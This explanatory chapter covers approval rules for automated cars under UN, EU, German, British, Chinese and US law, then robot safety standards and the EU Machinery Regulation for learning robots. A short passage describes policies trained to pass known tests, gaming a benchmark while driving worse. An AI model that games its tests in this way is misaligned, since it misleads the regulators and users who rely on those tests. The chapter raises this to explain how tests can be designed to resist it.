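A company that has trained a driving policy and put a shield around it must still convince outsiders that the car is safe enough. In the European Union, Japan and China, a public authority must approve the car before the maker can sell it. In the United States, makers certify their own cars against federal standards, and each state decides what else to require. On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first worldwide requirements for automated driving systems, written to fit both arrangements.

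### One set of requirements under two treaties

The forum, known as WP.29, adopted two texts with a shared technical basis because its members belong to two treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members, including the EU, Japan and South Korea, recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement, which also includes the United States, China and Canada. The law firm blog Inside Global Tech (2026) describes such global regulations as non-binding templates, while UN Regulations bind the countries that apply them.

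Regulation 185 is not yet in force. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News expected it to take effect about a month after the vote, but a notice from the United Nations (2026) dated 30 July gives the treaty's members six months to object. The regulation will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them do, so it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. It will not bind members that object, or members that give notice that they do not intend to apply it from the date it takes effect.

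The global regulation has no effect on makers until a country writes it into national law. According to *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US road safety agency NHTSA, each member should start its own process for adopting all or part of the text, and must give its reasons in writing if it decides that it cannot. In *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, the law firm Sidley Austin thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its own rules.

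Both texts apply from Level 3 upwards. Separate rules cover driver assistance, including supervised systems such as the one Tesla sells to its customers.

### What the maker has to prepare

The maker must run a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and controlling risks from the first design work until the last car leaves service. Independent auditors from inside and outside the company check the system periodically. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the authority also verifies that the company has a written safety policy, which must cover the company's structure and how it involves its staff in safety.

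Such audits can turn into paperwork inspections. Under the draft guidance on the UN rules, makers were expected to actively develop their staff's competence through structured training. A July 2026 proposal would instead have auditors check that training plans exist and are maintained. An auditor would learn more by tracing one reported fault from the engineer who noticed it to the software release that fixed it.

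The central document is the safety case, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the system is free from unreasonable risk. For the crossing in the earlier worked example, the maker might claim that the car hits pedestrians who step off the kerb no more often than a careful driver would. An invented outline of that part of the case could look like this:

| Argument | Evidence | What an assessor should ask |
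|---|---|---|
| The policy slows in time | A million simulated crossings | Do simulated pedestrians step out as often as real ones? |
| The car stops where the simulator predicts | Braking tests on a wet and a dry track | Did the tests include worn tyres? |
| The car notices people at the kerb | Recorded drives on public roads | How many of those people were children, or in the dark? |
| The shield catches the remaining errors | Tests with a deliberately faulty policy | Does the shield rely on the same perception system? |

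The evidence must come from simulation, test tracks and real roads, and the maker must show that its simulator is credible. In the earlier example, the car needed 24.6 metres to stop from 50 km/h on a wet road. If it needs 28 metres on the track, the maker has to correct the simulator and rerun every simulation that depended on wet braking. As Sidley explains, authorities may also demand demonstrations or further tests.

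After the sale, the maker must monitor the cars in service, investigate safety-relevant events, report them to the authorities and use what it learns to update its list of hazards. Crashes are too rare to reveal problems quickly, so regulators are also looking for warning signs. A European Commission working paper of October 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, tested several on a dataset containing 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead would rank a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving 88.3% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

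That result comes from human drivers, so it may not apply to driverless cars. A car that reacts faster than a person can follow more closely at the same risk, and a car with a perception fault may keep a safe distance from the vehicles it detects while failing to slow down for one it misses.

Finally, the car must carry a data recorder that stores safety-related information in a standard format. The draft also requires the maker to supply whatever outsiders need to interpret the data. The data can show that the system was driving and braked late, but may not show why if a single network turned the images into a driving decision.

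### How well does the car have to drive?

The conduct rules are general. Under the January 2026 draft quoted by Sidley, "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". The system must also detect and respond to whatever matters for its driving, and aim to reduce the severity of any collision it cannot avoid. Inside Global Tech also lists compliance with traffic law and safe handover between the system and a human. The draft gives no figure for any of these duties, so it does not specify how much room the system should give a cyclist.

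The first rule has a similar aim to Responsibility-Sensitive Safety and shares its weakness of covering only crashes that the car causes. The general standard goes further and requires the system to "perform at least at the level of a competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026).

This standard is stricter than matching the average driver. The earlier figure of one police-reported crash per 800,000 km equals 1.25 per million kilometres. If drunk, tired and reckless people drove 10% of the distance and caused 40% of the crashes, everyone else would have 0.83 crashes per million kilometres, or one every 1.2 million. A car that crashed once per million kilometres would crash less often than the average driver but more often than the careful majority.

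But the UN rules do not define the careful driver by a number. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a text that lets the maker choose the method but requires the maker to explain it and allow for national differences. The maker may compare the car with a model of a reference driver, judge the car's behaviour directly, or combine methods, and no approach has priority. The wider guidance document went before WP.29 in November 2026, with adoption planned for March 2027.

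The choice of method can decide whether the same crash counts as a failure. Suppose another car cuts in 17 metres ahead, travelling 10 m/s slower and holding its speed. A reference driver who reacts in 1.2 seconds and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs

$$10 \times 1.2 + \frac{10^2}{2 \times 7} \approx 19.1 \text{ metres}$$

and would hit it. One who reacts in 0.8 seconds needs about 15.1 metres and would not. A maker that chose the first driver could class the collision as one that no careful person would have avoided, although a car that responds in half a second could have avoided it easily. The guidance would be stronger if it required makers to publish the reaction times and braking they assumed, so that other people could check whether the reference driver was really careful.

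### Problems left for the second phase

The drafters know the rules are incomplete. A new round of work was due to begin in The Hague on 7 December 2026, and GlobalAutoRegs lists January 2029 as the latest date for final proposals from that round.

A British paper of September 2026 found that Regulation 185 has no specific provisions for assessing some of its requirements, and that it includes provisions for assessing things it does not require. An authority could therefore approve a car without testing whether it meets one of the requirements, or two authorities could test the same requirement differently.

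Another British paper proposed considering new requirements for what a car does when expected remote support does not arrive, as in the earlier example of a power cut. A maker could describe its plan for this in the safety case, but the paper suggests that the present rules do not fully cover it.

The rules also work poorly when one company makes the car and another makes the driving system. A supplier such as Momenta may want an authority to approve its system once, so that several car makers can install it. Britain's initial analysis found that this would avoid repeated assessments, but could leave legal responsibility unclear and let a supplier withhold information from the car maker. The same driving policy can behave differently in a vehicle with longer braking distances, so each installation would still need its own tests.

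Shortly before the vote, Sentient Futures proposed that the definition of "other road user" should include animals. The experts replied that the draft already listed animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). Some wondered whether cars would have to respond to insects. The experts agreed to return to the proposal in July. The definition could exclude insects by size, but drafters would still have to decide whether a car should brake hard for a hedgehog when another car is close behind.

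### Approval before sale

The main systems differ in who has to be convinced and in how far they have come:

| Place | Who decides | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 | An approval authority in one country, with recognition by the others | Members can object until the end of January 2027 |
| EU | National approval authorities | In force since 2022, amended in March 2026 |
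| Germany | A federal authority for the car, a state authority for the area | In force since 2021 |
| Great Britain | The transport ministry | Act passed in 2024, full system planned for late 2027 |
| China | National authorities | Standard published, binding on new types from July 2027 |
| United States | The maker, then the states | No federal rule on how the car must drive |

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers fully automated vehicles in three uses: carrying people or goods within a set area, travelling a fixed route between two points, and parking without a driver. A driverless taxi fits the first use, but a private car that drives itself anywhere fits none. Approval does not guarantee permission to operate, because member states keep the right to regulate such vehicles in traffic.

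The EU has also limited the number of driverless vehicles by approving them only as small series, which for passenger cars means up to 1,500 of one type a year. Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment of Automated Valet Parking* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 24 March 2026 removed this limit for automated parking. The amendment's recitals, reproduced by the legal database Europalov, cite the very low speeds in parking areas as a reason. The amendment did not permit a taxi fleet of Waymo's size.

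The EU defines unreasonable risk as an overall risk to occupants and other road users that is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable service. Read literally, this definition would allow the automation in the invented city described earlier, because total deaths fell even though more pedestrians and cyclists died. That result failed the standard of the Commission's own expert group. The definition also compares automation with manual driving in general, which is a lower standard than the UN's careful driver.

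European law is stricter on crash dilemmas. In 2021 Germany added part of its ethics commission's advice to its Road Traffic Act. The car's accident-avoidance system must give human life the highest priority, and if it cannot avoid endangering one person or another, it may not weigh them by personal characteristics. The technical annex to the EU regulation, as adopted in 2022, contains the same ban. It also forbids the car to put the protection of people inside it ahead of that of people outside. This limits the commercial temptation to favour passengers, which Bonnefon and colleagues' survey exposed.

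A maker can easily comply on paper by leaving age and gender out of its cost function, but showing that a learned policy complies is harder, because the camera images still contain that information and the policy may have learned to use it. An assessor could run pairs of simulated emergencies that differ only in whether the person ahead is a child or an adult, and compare what the car does. A difference would not prove a breach, because the car may slow earlier near a child on the prediction that children are more likely to run into the road, rather than on a judgement of whose life is worth more. Each simulation therefore has to begin after the person has stepped out, with the child and the adult moving in the same way.

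Germany also requires a human "technical supervisor", who can switch the system off remotely or approve a manoeuvre it proposes. The federal motor transport authority approves the vehicle, and the authority responsible under state law approves the area where it will operate. The second approval lets local officials ask about a particular school or level crossing that the vehicle's general approval may not cover.

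Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, British ministers must write safety principles under which authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and overall road safety will improve. The standard followed a long consultation. In a joint report, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission compared it with two alternatives, a car safer than the average driver and a car as safe as a driver who does not cause a crash through their own fault. Some respondents thought all three were too low. The Act makes a named company responsible for how the car drives and protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for the system's driving. The government planned to license pilot passenger services from spring 2026 and to have the full system working in the second half of 2027.

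China has gone furthest towards detailed national requirements. Its mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, covers Level 3 and Level 4 systems in cars, buses and lorries. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the government published it on 30 July 2026, and it will apply to new types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. If a Level 3 driver fails to take over when asked, the car must bring itself to a minimal risk condition and be able to change lanes to do so. China's delegate at the UN said the country based its rules on the draft global regulation and added more detailed provisions.

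### Self-certification in the United States

No federal official approves a car before sale in the United States. The maker declares that the car meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and the government can step in later with investigations and recalls. The standards cover things such as brakes, lights and crash protection, but not how software should drive. A conventional car with automated driving added can therefore meet all of them even if no one outside the company has examined the policy that drives it.

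Cars without ordinary controls are more difficult because many of the standards assume a driver. NHTSA evaluated 81 of these standards to find out how they apply to new designs, as its *Technical Translation Research; Request for Comment* (2025) describes. A maker whose car cannot meet a standard may apply for an exemption, which for commercial sale usually allows no more than 2,500 vehicles a year.

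Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, certified a vehicle with no steering wheel or pedals, and NHTSA investigated whether it was entitled to do so. In August 2025, the agency closed the investigation and granted an exemption for demonstration use, which did not give Zoox general permission to run a commercial service. Tesla's Cybercab raised the same issue in 2026, when its launch led to a federal inquiry into its certification. If Tesla needed an ordinary exemption, it could add at most 2,500 Cybercabs a year, fewer taxis than Waymo already has.

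Neither case is really about how well the car drives. A certification inquiry can establish that a vehicle lacks a required part, but it does not examine whether the policy makes the car give way to pedestrians.

Federal policy on driving behaviour still consists of voluntary guidance. On 31 July 2026, NHTSA opened a year-long comment period for a new version, which may include chapters on safety cases, remote assistance and behaviour after a crash. The SELF DRIVE Act, which Representative Bob Latta introduced in February 2026, would expand NHTSA's authority and aims to replace the separate state rules with a federal framework.

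Until then, the states set their own rules, which differ widely. *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (Ahsan, Al Hasan and colleagues, 2026) compares ten jurisdictions as of January 2026. Georgia and North Carolina require little more than registration, insurance and compliance with existing law. Arizona and Washington also require a plan for dealing with the police, a formal self-certification and reports after deployment. California, Texas, Pennsylvania and the District of Columbia require permission first.

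California has the most elaborate system. The Department of Motor Vehicles examines the vehicle and its technology, and the Public Utilities Commission regulates the passenger service, so a taxi company needs permits from both. They issue separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and commercial deployment. Each permit depends on the operational design domain that the company has certified, so extending a service from dry city streets to foggy motorways would mean returning to the authorities.

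Texas has required authorisation only since September 2025. It requires some basic features, such as a recording device, but sets no operational design domain of its own, and cities may not add rules. Ahsan and colleagues group Texas with California because both require a permit, but a permit requirement reveals little about how closely anyone has examined the car. The District of Columbia still requires a human behind the wheel.

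In a 2025 industry survey cited by Ahsan and colleagues, more than 93% of chief executives named a federal framework as the most important step towards safe deployment. This is weak evidence that a federal framework would improve safety, because companies would save money by dealing with one regulator. A stronger reason for one is that a small state may not have anyone who can judge a safety case, while a national agency could employ specialists for the whole country.

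### Do the rules cover how the policy learned?

Under the UN rules, a maker that used reinforcement learning would have the same main duties as one that wrote every driving rule by hand. The drafters prefer requirements that do not depend on the technology, partly because methods change faster than treaties. Training matters only indirectly, as part of the safety management system or as evidence in the safety case.

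The EU's application form, for example, has headings for the sensors, the maps, the software architecture and how the maker determines the system's logic. It has no heading for a reward function or training data, though a maker could describe both under the heading on the system's logic.

An assessor could use the reward function to decide what to examine. For example, a crash penalty as low as the 100 points discussed earlier would justify a closer look at the shield and the crash tests. But the reward should not decide the outcome, because a policy trained with a badly chosen penalty may still drive well, and an inaccurate simulator may cause a policy to fail even if its penalty was sensible.

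The UN's document on AI in road vehicles has little legal force. GlobalAutoRegs' *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024) records that WP.29 first discussed it as a resolution, then reduced it to guidance because the work was not mature enough. The adopted text recommends that makers validate AI systems before deployment, and it keeps the draft's advice to renew certification if an update significantly changes a certified function. GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial Intelligence in road vehicles* (2024) reports that Britain pointed out in November 2024 that several UN regulations require a functional safety assessment, but the UN has no framework for assessing AI inside a safety-critical system. A separate working group plans to submit a reference document on AI in June 2027.

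Deciding what counts as a significant change is especially hard for a learned policy. An update may alter millions of numbers in the network without changing the description of its function. A regulator that reviewed only updates with a large average change in behaviour could miss a deadly one. Suppose an update affects only the one crossing in 10,000 where a pedestrian is about to step out, and cuts the probability of slowing there from 99% to 1%. The average D_KL, the measure of difference between policies used in *World Engine*, would be about 0.00045. The harmless-looking shift from slowing 30% of the time to slowing 40% of the time gave 0.02, more than 40 times as much.

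Requiring full approval for every update would be safer but slow. If a maker releases 12 versions a year and each review takes two months, the authority has 24 months of work a year for one product, and fixes for known faults also have to wait. The Netherlands therefore proposed in October 2026 that authorities approve an "AI management system" covering how the maker handles data, model development, testing and changes. Authorities would then not have to approve each model update again.

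In Li and colleagues' experiment, an update made a planner much worse. A well-documented process could have produced the same result, which is a reason not to rely on the process alone. A reasonable compromise would let the maker release updates through an approved process, but only after the new version has passed every safety-critical scenario the old one passed, plus some that the authority chooses.

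This arrangement would no longer work if cars learned individually, because two cars with the same approval could come to behave differently, as the robot arms with a memory can. In a 2021 UN debate, one participant listed continuous learning by individual vehicles among the issues that regulators still had to address, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

Japan has asked for a closer look at end-to-end systems. According to its October 2026 paper, their decisions are hard to understand, their behaviour is hard to reproduce, and the cause of a crash is hard to find. The paper proposes identifying the problems before considering specific requirements. For now, engineers who want detailed guidance have to look to voluntary standards such as BSI's *Road vehicles safety and artificial intelligence*, which covers trained models in cars and the danger that their outputs are not good enough. The EU's general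 AI law adds little because it leaves most requirements for vehicles to vehicle legislation.

### Safety cases or fixed tests?

The UN rules depend more on management systems, safety cases and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, as Japan's co-chair of the drafting group explained in a session recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). US law, by contrast, requires federal standards to be specific and objective. The phrase "free from unreasonable risk" is neither, which is one reason the United States would struggle to adopt the global regulation as it stands.

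One argument for flexible requirements is that traffic varies too much for a fixed list of tests. The same list cannot suit both a slow campus shuttle and a motorway lorry, and it covers only a tiny share of the situations that either will meet. A car that passed 100 tests drawn at random from those situations could still fail in about 3% of all such situations, at the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval. AAMVA (2026), the association of US vehicle licensing authorities, supported the draft's preference for performance-based requirements over prescriptive ones.

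Reinforcement learning adds another objection to fixed tests. A maker that knows the tests in advance can build them into its simulator and reward the policy for passing. The tests would then act as a badly chosen reward function and would no longer reliably measure driving skill. DiffusionDriveV2 improved its score on an open-loop benchmark in a similar way, but drove worse than the original in closed loop.

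Safety cases have the opposite weakness, in that the maker writes them. It selects the evidence, chooses the reference driver and knows far more about the system than the assessor does. It can also seek approval from the national authority it finds easiest to convince. Other members of the 1958 agreement will recognise that approval, so a weak assessment in one country could put cars on the roads in many others. When Switzerland asked whether the rules on an authority's expertise also applied to countries that recognise another country's approval, Britain answered that they applied only to the country that grants it.

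The European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, objected to relying on audits for this reason. In its comments on the draft, it called for real driving tests in each country covered by an approval, to confirm that the car notices when it crosses a border and follows the local traffic rules. It also criticised the lack of an explicit test of whether the car anticipates hazards, for example by slowing before one has fully appeared. Driving the car near parked vans for an hour would test this more directly than reviewing documents.

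Regulators can use more than one method. The earlier UN Regulation 157, for automated lane keeping, combined set tests with an inspection of the maker's safety approach. In the text published by Lexploria, the system must not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable", and the maker must show this particularly for conditions that the tests do not cover. The guidance on the new rules also provides for confirmatory tests, in which an authority itself checks claims from the safety case.

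Those tests would be most useful if the authority varied them. It could publish that another vehicle will cut in 10 to 40 metres ahead, travelling up to 15 m/s slower than the car, on a wet or dry surface, and choose the exact values on the day. Some combinations would make a collision physically unavoidable, so the authority would judge those by how much the car slowed before impact. Training for such a test does little harm, because a policy that copes with the whole range has learned to handle cut-ins. It may still have learned nothing about a person lying in the road, so the authority would need another test or a convincing safety case for that.

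## What must the maker of a learning robot show?

In the European Union, driverless cars need approval from a public authority, but most robots do not. The makers of most machines check their own products against the law, record the evidence and attach the CE mark, which declares that the machine complies. Only certain types need examination by an outside body. Makers usually rely on technical standards for this evidence, and the main robot standards were developed around one kind of machine, an arm bolted to a factory floor.

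### What the older rules assume

The best-known standard is ISO 10218, from the International Organization for Standardization. Part 1 covers the robot alone, which ISO (2025) treats as an "incomplete machine" because it has no gripper, workpiece or task when it leaves its maker. A company called an integrator adds these, and Part 2 covers the finished installation. If the arm only moves car doors between two racks, the integrator can list the places where it might crush somebody and fence them off.

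The 2025 edition is the first major revision since 2011. According to OEM Magazine's *ISO Publishes New Industrial Robot Safety Standards*, it adds explicit requirements for functional safety, meaning the reliability of the parts that prevent accidents, and for cybersecurity. It also covers collaborative applications, in which people work beside a robot without a fence.

One way to protect people there is to stop the robot before they come within its reach. Mantis Robotics (2026) announced a certificate under ISO 10218-1 for a fenceless arm that moves at up to 10 metres per second and reaches 0.9 metres. If such an arm needed 0.3 seconds to detect a person and stop, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second would cover 48 centimetres in that time, so that process would have to begin while the person was still 48 centimetres outside the arm's reach. The area a walking robot can reach moves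 with it, so there is no fixed boundary to monitor.

Another way is to limit how hard the arm can hit. If the body behaves like a spring of stiffness k, the highest speed that keeps the force below a limit F is

$$v_{\max} = \frac{F}{\sqrt{\mu k}}, \qquad \mu = \frac{m_R\, m_H}{m_R + m_H}$$

where m_R is the effective mass of the moving arm and m_H that of the body part it hits. Take invented values of 200 newtons for F, 25,000 newtons per metre for k, 10 kilograms for the arm and 40 for a person's chest. The speed limit is then 0.45 metres per second. If the arm picks up a 10-kilogram box, the limit falls to 0.35.

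An integrator who knows that the arm will only carry such boxes can set the lower limit once, but a robot that picks up whatever its user asks for has no fixed load. The calculation is also useless if the robot is holding a kitchen knife, because a blade cuts skin at a small fraction of the permitted force. The maker could ban sharp objects, but the ban would work only if the robot recognised them.

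The reliability of a learned policy is similarly hard to show. Mantis lists 47 safety functions certified to Performance Level d, which corresponds to less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Engineers can calculate this rate for a sensor and a brake from the failure rates of their parts, but that method doesn't work for a neural network, whose mistakes do not come from worn parts. To show the same rate by testing alone, with 95% confidence, a maker would need about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure, or 1,000 robots running day and night for four months. This is a strong reason to keep the learned policy out of the safety functions and put a simpler shield around it.

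### Stopping a robot that has to balance

The older rules also assume that a machine becomes safe when it loses power. A factory arm has brakes that lock when the current stops, but a standing humanoid falls over. As a rough model, treat the robot as a stiff, uniform rod of length L that pivots at its feet. Its top reaches the floor at a speed of

$$v = \sqrt{3gL}$$

If a robot 1.7 metres tall loses power and topples without bending, its head hits the floor at about 7 metres per second, or 25 km/h. The fall takes about 1.2 seconds if the robot was leaning by 5 degrees when the power failed, and releases about 500 joules if it weighs 60 kilograms. A real robot's knees would probably fold, which would change where it lands and how hard, but it could still hit anyone standing within 1.7 metres.

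The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, requires an emergency stop to halt the dangerous process as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks". The device may trigger protective movements and does not have to cut the power at once. Other clauses require that a power failure not create a hazard and that the machine be stable enough not to fall. A humanoid that collapses onto someone when its emergency stop is pressed would not meet these requirements.

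A suitable stop would build on the powered crouch described earlier:

1. The robot abandons its task and ignores new commands from the policy that was directing it.
2. If a hand is pressing on somebody, it lets go or backs away. Otherwise it keeps hold of what it is carrying.
3. The legs stay powered and take a step if the robot needs one to recover its balance.
4. The robot lowers itself into a crouch or a sitting position, away from anyone nearby.
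5. Mechanical brakes lock the joints, and only then does the power go off.

Engineers call this a category 1 stop, meaning a controlled stop followed by removal of power. Factory machines already use it, for example to slow a heavy spindle. The stop needs little energy, since a robot that draws 1 kilowatt for 3 seconds uses less than one watt-hour.

If the balance software is at fault, the robot needs an independent controller to lower it to the ground. Without one, the robot can still make its fall less dangerous by folding its knees before it topples. Halving the height of its centre of mass this way halves the energy left for the impact.

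A maker should test the stop mid-stride, on a slope, with a load, with a low battery and while somebody pushes the robot. Ten points in the stride, five loads and four surfaces make 200 combinations, and 15 trials of each make 3,000 stops. Even if the robot never fell, the upper 95% confidence limit on its fall rate would be about one per 1,000 stops.

### Standards for balancing robots

No published ISO standard was written for industrial robots that balance. According to BSI, the British standards body, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot that moves around, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes machines that balance actively, and ISO 13482, for service robots, does not cover industrial sites. ISO is preparing a new standard for these robots, ISO 25785-1.

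| Standard | Robots covered | Main exclusions | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-1 | Industrial robots | Service robots and consumer products | Third edition published in February 2025 |
| ISO 13482 | Personal and professional service robots | Industrial and medical uses | 2014 edition, with a final draft awaiting approval in June 2026 |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial robots that must balance actively | Any use outside industry | Committee draft in June 2026 |

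ISO defines the robots in the new standard as those that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, whatever their shape. They include two-legged, four-legged and wheeled machines. ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다* reports a talk by Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the US trade association A3. She said the industry had found it hard to agree on what a humanoid is. More than 120 experts from 17 countries were working on the text, and publication was planned for about May 2028.

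The new standard covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access, so it would not protect a customer in a shop. For other places, it refers makers to standards such as ISO 13482. A humanoid that unloads crates in a closed stockroom and then carries them onto the shop floor would therefore be subject to a different standard in each place, although it would be just as likely to fall in either. ISO has a working draft of safety requirements common to industrial and service robots, which could reduce this problem.

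These standards are voluntary, but customers and regulators can make them hard to avoid. In the EU, once the European Commission cites a European version of a standard in the *Official Journal*, a machine that follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. DIN, the German standards body, lists a project begun in March 2026 to adopt ISO 25785-1 as a European standard. In September, Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reported on a guide covering five ISO texts on the safety of humanoids and legged robots, none of which ISO had published.

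China is producing standards faster. In early 2026, a technical committee under its industry ministry presented a six-part national system of standards for humanoid robots, written with help from more than 120 institutions. One part covers safety and ethics. According to *КМГ*, a report in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, the part on robot "brains" covers the full life cycle of data and the training and deployment of models, so it addresses learning more directly than the scope of ISO 25785-1 does.

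In August, the ministry published a draft guideline for at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots by 2028, and the consultation closed on 23 September. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) lists methods for grading capabilities, unique identifiers for robots, and assessments of their social impact among the proposals. The guideline only plans the standards, so it does not yet set a force limit or a stopping test for a maker to meet.

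### What EU law will require

The Machinery Regulation replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. Under both, the maker must assess the risks, remove or reduce them, and keep technical documents for the authorities. The new law also deals with machines whose behaviour develops. The maker's risk assessment must include hazards that it can foresee from this intended development, and the machine's control system must meet several conditions:

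- It must keep the machine within its "defined task and movement space".
- It must not let learning change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard.
- It must record data on safety-related decisions, which the maker keeps for a year.
- People must be able to correct the machine at all times.

A factory can easily define a robot's task and the space it moves in. This is harder for a home robot that takes spoken instructions, because "tidy the kitchen" could include lifting a pan of hot oil. The maker could set limits, such as no stairs, no objects above 5 kilograms and nothing hot or sharp. An assessor could test each of these, whereas a definition such as "household assistance" would exclude almost nothing.

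The regulation still favours physical barriers in places. The minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) record a French paper on the revision of ISO 12100, the general standard for machine safety. The revised standard would allow other protection where guards are impractical, which France considered incompatible with the regulation's requirement for physical barriers. The experts agreed to align the two texts. This matters for robots too, because a humanoid that hands tools to a worker cannot do so from behind a guard.

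### When an outside body must examine the robot

A notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state, must assess any safety component with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and any safety system of this kind that a maker builds into a machine. It may examine a sample of the design, approve the maker's whole quality system or check each unit. For a built-in system, this requirement covers only that system, so the maker remains responsible for the rest of the robot.

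Whether a robot needs compulsory assessment therefore depends on whether it uses learning for safety, not on how dangerous it is. A 60-kilogram humanoid with a learned walking policy could avoid assessment if conventional software handled its safety functions, while a small arm that used a self-evolving network to detect hands would need it. The rule gives makers a useful incentive to keep safety functions simple, but also a reason to argue that a learned function has nothing to do with safety.

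It is hard to decide whether balance control is a safety function. The regulation defines a safety function as one that carries out a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk. A policy that lowers the robot into a crouch during an emergency stop clearly fits this definition. The ordinary walking policy also keeps the robot from falling on people, though a maker might say that it exists only to move the robot. The more convincing reading is that balance is a safety function whenever the risk assessment relies on it to prevent a fall.

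It is also unclear whether a policy that no longer learns is "self-evolving". In ordinary language it is not, because its parameters stay the same. Intertek, a certification company, argues that a model with fixed parameters may still qualify if training made it respond flexibly to new inputs. That definition would cover almost every neural network, and Intertek has a commercial interest in a broad one. But a test based only on parameters would miss the robot arm in *VLRLA*, which changed its behaviour by remembering earlier attempts while its parameters stayed fixed. A better test would be whether experience can lead the robot to take a different safety-related action in the same situation.

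The Commission is writing a non-binding guide to the regulation. By November 2026 it had released four chapters, but its editorial group had not agreed on the chapter on AI safety functions, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. With weeks to go before the law applies, a cautious maker of a learned safety function would have to plan for outside assessment.

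### How the AI Act applies to robots

Robot makers originally faced both the Machinery Regulation and the EU's AI Act, which sets general rules for high-risk AI systems. On 27 July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery into the group of products, including cars, to which most of the AI Act's high-risk requirements do not apply directly.

The Commission must instead add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, training data, human oversight, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from the French occupational risk organisation EUROGIP, says the aim is to reorganise the duties rather than remove them, but that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

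For up to 18 months, robots will be subject to the Machinery Regulation's clauses on learning but not to the fuller AI requirements. The largest gap is in monitoring. The regulation requires manufacturers to act when they have reason to believe a product does not comply, and to test samples or keep a register of complaints where the risks call for it. The AI Act also requires a plan for collecting evidence on how the system performs in use.

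The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component. AI meant only for convenience, automation or better performance does not count as performing a safety function. But the definition still includes a component whose failure endangers people, so a maker should not be able to exclude a walking policy just by calling it a performance feature.

### Changes after the sale

Anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a machine takes on the duties of a manufacturer, including a new conformity assessment. A change is substantial only if the original maker did not foresee or plan it, it creates a hazard or increases a risk, and it requires new guards, new protective devices or extra measures for stability or strength.

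Suppose a maker sends its laundry robots an update that raises their walking speed from 0.5 to 1 metre per second, which quadruples the energy of a collision. Because the maker planned the update, it is not a substantial modification, but the maker must still ensure that its products comply. The robot must also log each new version of its safety software for five years. An authority could use that log to reconstruct what happened after an injury, but the logging rule does not require anyone to test the faster robot first. The maker would have a stronger case if it set a maximum speed in the original risk assessment, tested the emergency stop at that speed, and prevented any update from exceeding it.

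The same approach suits a robot that adapts by itself. Its memory may determine which plate it puts the fruit on, while its limits on speed, force and reach stay fixed. The maker can then test the robot with an empty memory, a long and ordinary one, and one deliberately filled with bad examples.

According to their published scopes, the ISO standards cover a robot's design and the information its maker supplies, so a certificate is evidence about the version the certifier examined. China's proposed identifiers would show which robot was involved in an accident. To show how the robot behaved that day, the record would also need the software version and, for an adaptive robot, the contents of its memory.

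### The factory and the home

After the maker has assessed a factory robot's risks, European employers must assess the risks to their own workers, based on the actual floor, the task and the people nearby. The employer can mark out a walking route, train staff and take a faulty robot out of service. If a company retrains a robot for a job its maker never planned, and the new job requires a new guard, the company becomes responsible as a manufacturer.

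At home, the maker's assessment is usually the only one. It has to cover predictable misuse, which for a humanoid surely includes a child hanging from its arm. An arm moving one metre above the floor is level with an adult's waist but a five-year-old's face, so a force limit set for adults at work could be dangerous for a child. An owner who modifies a robot for personal use does not become a manufacturer, even if the change is substantial. This rule is reasonable for harmless changes such as repainting, but less so when an owner teaches a robot a dangerous task, such as carrying boiling water past a toddler.

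Some home robots might not come under the Machinery Regulation. It excludes household appliances for domestic use that fall under the EU's laws on low-voltage or radio equipment, and almost any home robot with Wi-Fi is radio equipment. A maker could argue that a humanoid that folds laundry is a household appliance, like a washing machine. The argument is weak if the robot can also climb stairs and lift a person's belongings, but the regulation does not define "household appliance". The Commission should settle this before such robots are common, because if they were excluded, the clauses on learning and emergency stops would not apply to them in homes, where no employer checks the risks.

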